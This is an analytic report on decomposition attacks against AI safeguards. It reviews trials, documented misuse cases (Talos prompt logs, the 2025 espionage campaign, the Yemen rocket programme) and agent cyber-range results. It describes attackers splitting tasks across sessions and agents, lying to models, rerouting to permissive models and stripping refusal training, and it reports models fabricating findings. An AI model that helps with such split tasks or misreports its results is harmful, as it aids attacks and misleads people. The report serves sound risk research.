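Recent evidence on experts comes mainly from written work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 doctoral-level biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

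Laboratory trials have mostly tested novices, although a specialist who lacks one skill may be closer to success. According to the METR commentary, trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to a real threat needs stricter oversight. Active Site found that AI produced no detectable increase in the number of beginners who finished, but that result can't be applied to a trained biologist who needs help with an unfamiliar step.

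## What recorded cases of misuse show

Records of real misuse can show whether anyone has combined AI answers to harmless-looking subtasks into a working attack outside an experiment. They cover people who chose their own goals, worked for as long as they liked and often had something to hide, whereas trials measure what volunteers do with a model in a fixed number of hours. But the records are much weaker evidence of uplift than trials, because they have no comparison group.

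Each case raises four questions: whether the actor split the task, whether they combined the parts, whether the result worked, and what they could have done without AI. Answers to the first three are evidence of use, and only the fourth concerns uplift, meaning the capability that AI added. An actor who asked an AI for help and then succeeded may still have relied on another source.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

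In August 2026 Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from machines on which attackers had run AI coding assistants. Such logs are unusually informative because they can record what the attackers asked for, what they built and what went wrong. Talos lists splitting work across sessions and files among the methods that got past safeguards, but doesn't count how many actors used it. Most of the actors it describes got help without sophisticated deception, so many may not have needed to split their work.

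The table applies the four questions to five of the cases.

| What the actor built | Was the task split? | Did the parts come together? | Did the result work? | Skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for flooding websites with traffic | No clear sign of it | Yes, in a basic form | The actor seemed to control nearly 2,000 devices, but Talos reports no attack with the tool | Little understanding of programming |
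| A bulk-mail platform | Over five sessions, with the aim mostly in the open | Yes, with persistent faults | Partly, until a large mail provider began to limit the messages | Expert in mail, weak in programming |
| A system for stealing login details | Unknown, as Talos recovered no conversations | Yes, though some features didn't work as described | It collected data from 54 targets | Could run an intrusion but not develop new methods |
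| Hephaestus, an automated intrusion toolkit | Yes | Yes | Several successful break-ins | Unknown |
| A network of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency | Unknown | Yes | Up to 582 machines mined at once and earned money | Competent operator, weaker programmer |

The Hephaestus toolkit is the clearest example of a decomposition attack among these cases. Its operators divided each intrusion among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and wrote 15 playbooks for separate stages. No agent had the whole goal. The toolkit could run an operation from start to finish unattended, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused anything. Recombining subtasks can therefore work against real systems, at least when someone has planned in advance how they fit together. That planning takes knowledge of how intrusions unfold, although Talos expects others to use AI to build and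 improve similar toolkits.

The bulk-mail case shows how an actor can compensate for missing skills. The operator knew how mail providers treat large senders but left nearly all the programming to the model, sometimes telling it only to do everything. A standard check of the sender's identity failed throughout the recorded period. The delivery statistics were often implausible, and the operator noticed this and made the model investigate its earlier work. A substantial share of the sessions were spent on faults that the model's previous changes had introduced. The operator couldn't have written the code but could still tell that its output was wrong, and this kind of error detection makes retries worthwhile.

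The person who built the flooding tool was in a weaker position. The model supplied a basic version and began to object only later, when the purpose had become clearer. By then the person had the tool but couldn't repair or extend it without more help from the model, which now resisted.

Talos concludes that unskilled actors can assemble malicious projects that technically work but have limited functions, and that they can do little to improve them. Skilled actors built far more. Both sides of the dispute over recomposition can cite this result. People with little understanding of programming got working tools, which they couldn't have done if recombining answers took as much expertise as some sceptics suggest. But their projects would look more like the experts' if models had made expertise unimportant. The novices' limits are more reassuring for some harms than for others, since a crude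 tool may be enough to knock a small website offline but useless against a bank.

The logs don't show whether novices or experts gained more from AI, because they record only what each achieved with its help. Suppose each project had a score out of ten, and AI raised a novice's from 0 to 3 and an expert's from 7 to 9. The logs would contain only the 3 and the 9, and a reader might conclude that the expert had benefited more, although the novice gained 3 points and the expert 2.

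The mining operation shows how easily AI use can be mistaken for uplift. AI assistants were present throughout the actor's servers and the operation made money, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the creation or deployment of the mining tools.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of AI carrying out an attack is a Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers' software used Claude to break each operation into technical tasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked progress and combined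 the results across sessions.

This case has the structure of a decomposition attack, except that the orchestrating model was itself strong and safety-trained. The operators also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, so the case doesn't show how much splitting the task achieved by itself.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

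The investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the attackers got into between one in eight and one in six of their targets. Anthropic gives no success rate for a similar group working without AI, so it is unclear whether this rate is higher or lower than usual.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was manageable here because anyone can test a password by trying it.

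The 80% to 90% figure measures the share of the work that AI did, not uplift, which is how much AI added to what the attackers could do. The group behind the campaign was well funded and relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so it could probably have carried out similar intrusions with more staff. AI most likely let it attempt more of them at once, which is a real gain for a spy agency but weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

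### Intrusions in 2026

Later cases involve attackers with fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist used agents for much of the work and tested a new method of entry in a practice environment while developing it. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets and took, among other things, about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns.

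One person would have struggled to do all this by hand, so the case is better evidence of uplift than the espionage campaign. It still doesn't measure the uplift, because Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do before using AI. The success rate of one in three also doesn't mean that the activist was more capable than the Chinese state group, whose targets may have had much better defences.

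Another operation, by a Chinese-speaking group, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent split the work among many others at once, and saved notes let the group resume a campaign where it had stopped. The group also had agents search security products for unknown flaws. The agents wrote code to exploit a suspected flaw, tried it on a laboratory copy of the product and revised it until it worked. Quick tests served the same purpose in the Microsoft experiments. At least two of the operators were not beginners. They were studying at a university's school of computing and communications, and one had been an intern at a security company.

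Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and judges that several of these campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled people. None of them depended on a wholly new kind of attack. Both points fit the view that AI mostly replaced labour, but the first is the investigators' estimate, made without a comparison group.

Some operations achieved little. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites. The articles were finished and fitted together as the company intended, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. In a separate case, a criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

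### The Las Vegas explosion

The case most often cited as decomposed misuse with physical harm is an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. A US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it blew up, and police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Brown and colleagues open their paper with the case as an example of someone who got help by asking harmless-looking questions instead of asking how to build a bomb.

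The evidence that he split the task to hide its purpose is weak. Brown and colleagues quote some of his milder questions, but an account in the AI Incident Database describes police slides that also include direct questions about explosives. He may have asked several questions simply because he wanted to know several things.

The soldier assembled a device that exploded, but it isn't clear that it worked as he intended. Catalini (2025), in *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, reports that almost a week later officials still didn't know exactly what had set it off. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had virtually no damage. The sheriff initially thought that the soldier had planned something more destructive and that the truck had absorbed much of the blast. In his notes, however, the soldier described a stunt and indicated that he didn't mean to kill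 anyone else. In a later report, summarised by The Black Vault, police considered the device capable of causing mass casualties. The limited damage could have been a failure, luck or roughly what he wanted, depending on which account is right.

There is little sign that Matthew Livelsberger needed ChatGPT. He had served in the army since 2006. Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025), in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound*, quote a federal explosives agent who found the device less sophisticated than one would expect from someone with his experience. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device, but these remarks don't address whether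 Livelsberger needed it. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but nothing in the public record suggests that he would have failed without it.

Police recovered his chat history, but the Defense Department classified a document he had left, and federal authorities took over the investigation. Outsiders therefore can't compare the answers he received with what he built.

### A failed rocket test

A weapons case in Anthropic's 2026 report is a better example of deliberate splitting. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software. The group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. It also ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked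 many of the requests but not all.

The group fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever had an operational weapon, but Anthropic had only a limited view of the programme.

The test may have failed because of Claude's code, the hardware or how they worked together, and Anthropic doesn't say which. The test also gave the group data for another attempt, so its failure doesn't prove that the approach couldn't succeed. According to Anthropic, the actors in this and its other weapons development cases already had the relevant hardware and experience with it. They are more like the specialist who lacks one skill than the novice who lacks most.

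### Five biology projects

The same report describes five cases in which people Anthropic calls working scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. All of them reached Claude through resellers or from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

In the first case, researchers planned to make a virus more dangerous at a military institute, and Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with the grant application. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer later changed it to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. Claude still helped edit the research outputs. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu viruses that adapt to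 mammals. Safeguards kept that researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models mainly gave clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

Claude produced its most complete work in the third case, where Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The application was for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed experiment aimed to weaken a virus, which is one reason the filters did not block it, but the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. Both researchers described largely medical aims, and Claude helped with little interruption.

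None of the five cases is a clear decomposition attack. Some users obscured parts of their work, such as the identity of a toxin in progress reports, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone splitting a hidden project into harmless-looking questions and then combining the answers. The users did put together documents, data analyses and computer designs. Anthropic reports no weapon, and no laboratory result that it traces to Claude's help.

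The scientists would probably have pursued much of this research anyway. They had training and institutional support, and the data in the bird flu case suggested that the research group had the viruses. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves a scientist time, but the application is only a request for money to do experiments that may not work.

Assessments differ on how alarming the cases are. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and said it showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Anthropic is more cautious, saying the cases are evidence that researchers linked to states of concern seek out its models for work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but don't show that biological threats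 aided by Claude are imminent. A 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

What Anthropic has published supports its own reading better than Weber's. Weber's may still be correct, since a state programme could give scientists tasks without telling them the purpose, as the Soviet programme did. Neither Claude nor the scientist using it would then know what the tasks were for.

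### What investigators can't see

AI companies can report only the misuse they detect. A decomposition attack that works as intended leaves only harmless-looking requests, perhaps spread over several accounts or companies, so the most successful attacks are the least likely to be reported. Anthropic also seldom sees attackers combine the answers. In the espionage case it could see only the use of Claude, and it says it loses visibility into influence operations once they go live.

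People who investigate the damage, by contrast, can see that an attack worked but usually not how the attacker prepared it. Cisco Talos (2026) reviewed incidents from early 2026 and reported the first case in its incident response work in which it could document the use of a specific AI tool. The prompt logs come closer to showing both the preparation and the result, but Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers had exposed them by accident. Hackers who make that mistake may be less careful, and perhaps less skilled, than those who don't.

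These gaps can make attackers' success rate look lower or higher than it is. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with a model's help and 20 succeed, a rate of 2%. If the company detects 30% of the failures but only 5% of the successes, it will see 294 failures and one success, a rate of about 0.3%. If it then publishes its ten most striking cases, including the success, the rate among published cases will be 10%. Anthropic says its published cases aren't typical misuse, so the share of them that succeeded doesn't show how often attackers succeed overall.

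Investigators would learn more by comparing the same group's record before and after it began to use AI, with similar targets in both periods, than by counting more incidents without such a comparison. A ban could also serve as a rough test, because a sharp drop in a group's output after it lost access would suggest that the model had helped. But the developer of the platform in the first biology case returned within days, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Banned users can also switch to a model with fewer restrictions, as one of the hackers in the Talos logs did after a refusal.

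## How agents and stronger open models change the attacker's problem

An attacker who moves from a restricted model to an open-weight one avoids most refusals but usually gets a weaker model. In 2026 this disadvantage shrank. Agents now do much of the work that attackers used to do themselves between questions, which makes it easier to recombine the answers. The best open-weight models also trail the closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so attackers may not need to split the task at all.

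### What an agent can take over

Besides getting answers, an orchestrator has to plan the subtasks, track results, test the fragments and fix any mismatches. An agent can do each of these jobs, and each job reduces a different kind of failure.

| Job | Failure it reduces | When the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next step | Steps missing from the plan | No result comes back to reveal the gap |
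| Keeping track of results | Lost context and repeated questions | The notes record a wrong answer as settled |
| Testing each fragment | Errors that spread to later steps | There is no quick test |
| Repairing mismatches | Parts that don't fit together | The agent can't tell which part is at fault |

When Maria built her tool-shed application one question at a time, she had to notice and describe each fault. An agent given the whole job can test the application by lending and returning an imaginary drill, then find and fix the same faults, so she only has to say what she wants.

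Testing works less well if the agent misunderstands the goal. If Maria's neighbours are allowed to keep a tool for a week and the agent assumes a month, it will probably make the same mistake in the program and in the test, so the program will pass. A second agent running on the same model may share the assumption, for the same reason that extra votes from one model add little when its errors are correlated.

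An agent also can't speed up a physical process or do the manual work, so Maria's cheese would still take her six months.

A safety-trained model may refuse to plan an attack, so the capabilities of the best closed agents are only indirect evidence of what an attacker's orchestrator can do.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from March 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours. The post's author had expected the best models to reach about 24 hours by the end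 of 2026.

The post also warns against taking the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long a human would need for them. The public figures lag behind the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may skip some releases for lack of capacity, and the data file that Metavert read in October had last changed in May.

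The growth in AI agents' time horizons is clearer than any single estimate of its rate. According to AISI's May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results imply that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For its own hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, an 8-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by about 2.8, and a 4.7-month doubling time would multiply it by about 6.

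Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded almost every time on even the longest of these tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tasks can no longer measure the limit of their abilities. AISI also limited how much text the models could process, so the results understate what they can do with a higher limit.

A longer horizon helps an attacker even without retries. Doubling an agent's horizon raises its chance of completing a task it used to complete half the time to about 71%, if its failure rate stays constant during the task. The chance rises to about 63% if the failure rate falls as the task goes on, an assumption that later fitted METR's data better. But most of METR's tasks are self-contained, so they are weaker evidence of whether an agent can use what it learns on one computer to get into another, which is closer to recomposition.

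### Attacks on practice networks

AISI tests that ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

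If all 32 steps were necessary and errors were independent, an agent that completed 30% of its attacks would have to get through each step about 96.3% of the time, after any retries, and one that completed 60% would have to do so about 98.4% of the time. Small improvements at each step can therefore double the share of attacks that succeed. However, each model made only ten attempts, so the difference between these two could easily be chance.

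AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted attack route. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

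The agents received an objective but no plan. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. These are an orchestrator's jobs, so the result is strong evidence that a model can do all of them in one long task without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

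The security company Irregular also found a large improvement in its own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, success at the "hard" level rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

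### From a practice network to a defended one

A cyber range gives the attacker more chances than a real network would. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts if failures have no consequences. If half of the failed attempts led defenders to lock the intruder out permanently, the chance would fall to about 46%.

The Last Ones has no defenders. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but nobody investigates alerts or responds to an intrusion. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a real security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack. Zorz lists other conditions that helped the agents. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, the software lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than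 AISI intended.

Other differences make it hard to tell whether Zero Energy is easier or harder than a typical company network. It is small and has no cloud services, no real users to trick, and none of the forgotten old systems that often give intruders a way in. Many organisations are probably less well protected than this range, even if someone monitors their networks. The results therefore apply best to networks with good technical controls and no effective response to intrusions. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

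Agents already appear to succeed against weak defences outside the ranges. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In late September, he wrote that nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of software fixes.

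By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or closed models from illegal resellers. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker would have lacked. So far, agents seem mainly to have added speed, scale and persistence. The NCSC's cases don't establish that agents can repeat the Zero Energy result against an organisation that responds to them.

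### GLM-5.3

The models that solved Zero Energy are closed, so their developers can monitor how people use them and withdraw access. Developers can't do either with a model that anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

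Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed the public release for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known software flaws.

Two assessments in September supported the view that this was a large step for open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete working exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. It also cites CAISI's 17 September assessment, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

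In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this contrast because it competes with Z.ai and restricted the release of its own comparable model. AISI points out that people with access to a model's parameters can often easily reverse its training to refuse, so the exact rate matters little for an attacker who runs the model privately.

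Complete attacks are still much harder for GLM-5.3 than single exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the measure is generous because it counts a scenario as completed even if other attempts at it failed. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, so an attacker who gives such a model a long task may also have to check that it did what it was told.

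An attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has little reason to use a decomposition attack for any task the model can complete. The request won't be reported to anyone, and keeping the task whole avoids losing context between subtasks. Some people may still lack the hardware. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, one version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters. That is about ten times as many as the most successful orchestrator in the Microsoft study. But an attacker can rent computers, and a group needs only one member who can set the model up.

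### Why uplift can fall while capability rises

A better local model is better at assembling fragments, which increases the uplift from decomposition because the model completes a larger share of the tasks it needs help with. It also completes more tasks alone, which reduces the uplift because there are fewer tasks on which a consultant can make a difference.

Let $h$ again be the success rate with the harness but no consultant, and $s$ the share of tasks the consultant could complete if it were willing. Assume that the consultant can do everything the local model can. If the local model recovers a share $r$ of the remaining tasks with the consultant's help, its total success rate is

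$$c = h + r(s-h),$$

and the uplift from the consultant is $r(s-h)$. An increase in either $h$ or $r$ raises the total, as long as the attacker isn't already completing everything the consultant can do. But an increase in $h$ lowers the uplift unless $r$ rises enough to make up for it.

Suppose researchers test the same 100 tasks two years in a row. The last two rows of the table show what could happen in the second year if the consultant also improves.

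| | Local model alone | Consultant, if willing | Only the consultant can do | Share recovered | Uplift | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 80 | 60 | 30% | 18 | 38 |
| Second year, same consultant | 65 | 80 | 15 | 60% | 9 | 74 |
| Second year, better consultant | 65 | 95 | 30 | 60% | 18 | 83 |
| Second year, better consultant but harder planning | 65 | 95 | 30 | 20% | 6 | 71 |

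With the same consultant, uplift falls from 18 tasks to 9, while the share recovered rises from 30% to 60% and the attacker's total nearly doubles, from 38 to 74. A researcher who reported only the uplift might conclude that attackers had become less dangerous, and one who reported only the share recovered might conclude that the consultant had become more useful to them.

This happened in the biology experiments by Brown and colleagues. GPT-5 helped their small Qwen model but did not improve a much larger one, which still ended with the higher score.

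Uplift measures how much harm the consultant's developer could prevent by refusing every subtask, which in the example is 18 tasks in the first year and 9 in the second. A company or government deciding how well to protect itself needs to know the attacker's total. Most of the increase in that total comes from the better local model, which completes 45 more tasks alone. That increase would belong in an assessment of the decision to release the open model rather than one of the consultant.

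Better local models also solve more of the tasks in an uplift test on their own, which leaves less room for a consultant to improve the score. In hacking this happens quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes a security company whose founder says its agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. Researchers who want to measure a consultant's contribution therefore have to keep adding tasks that the newest open models fail.

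### Tasks that only closed models can do

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restrictions on the closed model Mythos Preview no longer achieve much. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. If he is right, a moderately capable agent that works privately on many kinds of task could help criminals more than an excellent one that refuses some of them.

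The argument is strong for tasks that open models can already do but weaker at the frontier, where the strongest models are still closed and improving. In the example, a better consultant brings uplift back to 18 tasks, as high as in the first year. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one of them may solve Zero Energy in 2027, but until then anyone who wants that capability has to get it from a closed model. AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare, but AISI doesn't predict that the gap will stay the same.

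Developers are also making closed models harder to use in this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More importantly for decomposition, OpenAI has made its safeguards better at considering earlier conversations, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% figure doesn't measure how often Astra would refuse harmless-looking subtasks, and an attacker may spread those across several accounts or AI companies.

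Frontier tasks may also be harder to split. On a range with a planted route, an orchestrator can make progress by finding the next expected weakness. Zero Energy has no such route, so the agents had to work out the steps themselves. A weaker local model might not know what to ask, even if a consultant could answer every question. In the last row of the example, the local model recovers only 20% of the tasks beyond its own ability, and uplift drops to 6 even though the consultant has improved.

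The available measurements don't settle which effect is larger. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this kind of result whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If GLM-5.2 lacked one skill, a consultant might supply it and the attack could continue. If it had lost track of the plan, one more good answer probably wouldn't help. Researchers could test this by giving stalled agents the solution to the step where they stopped and recording how many go on to finish.
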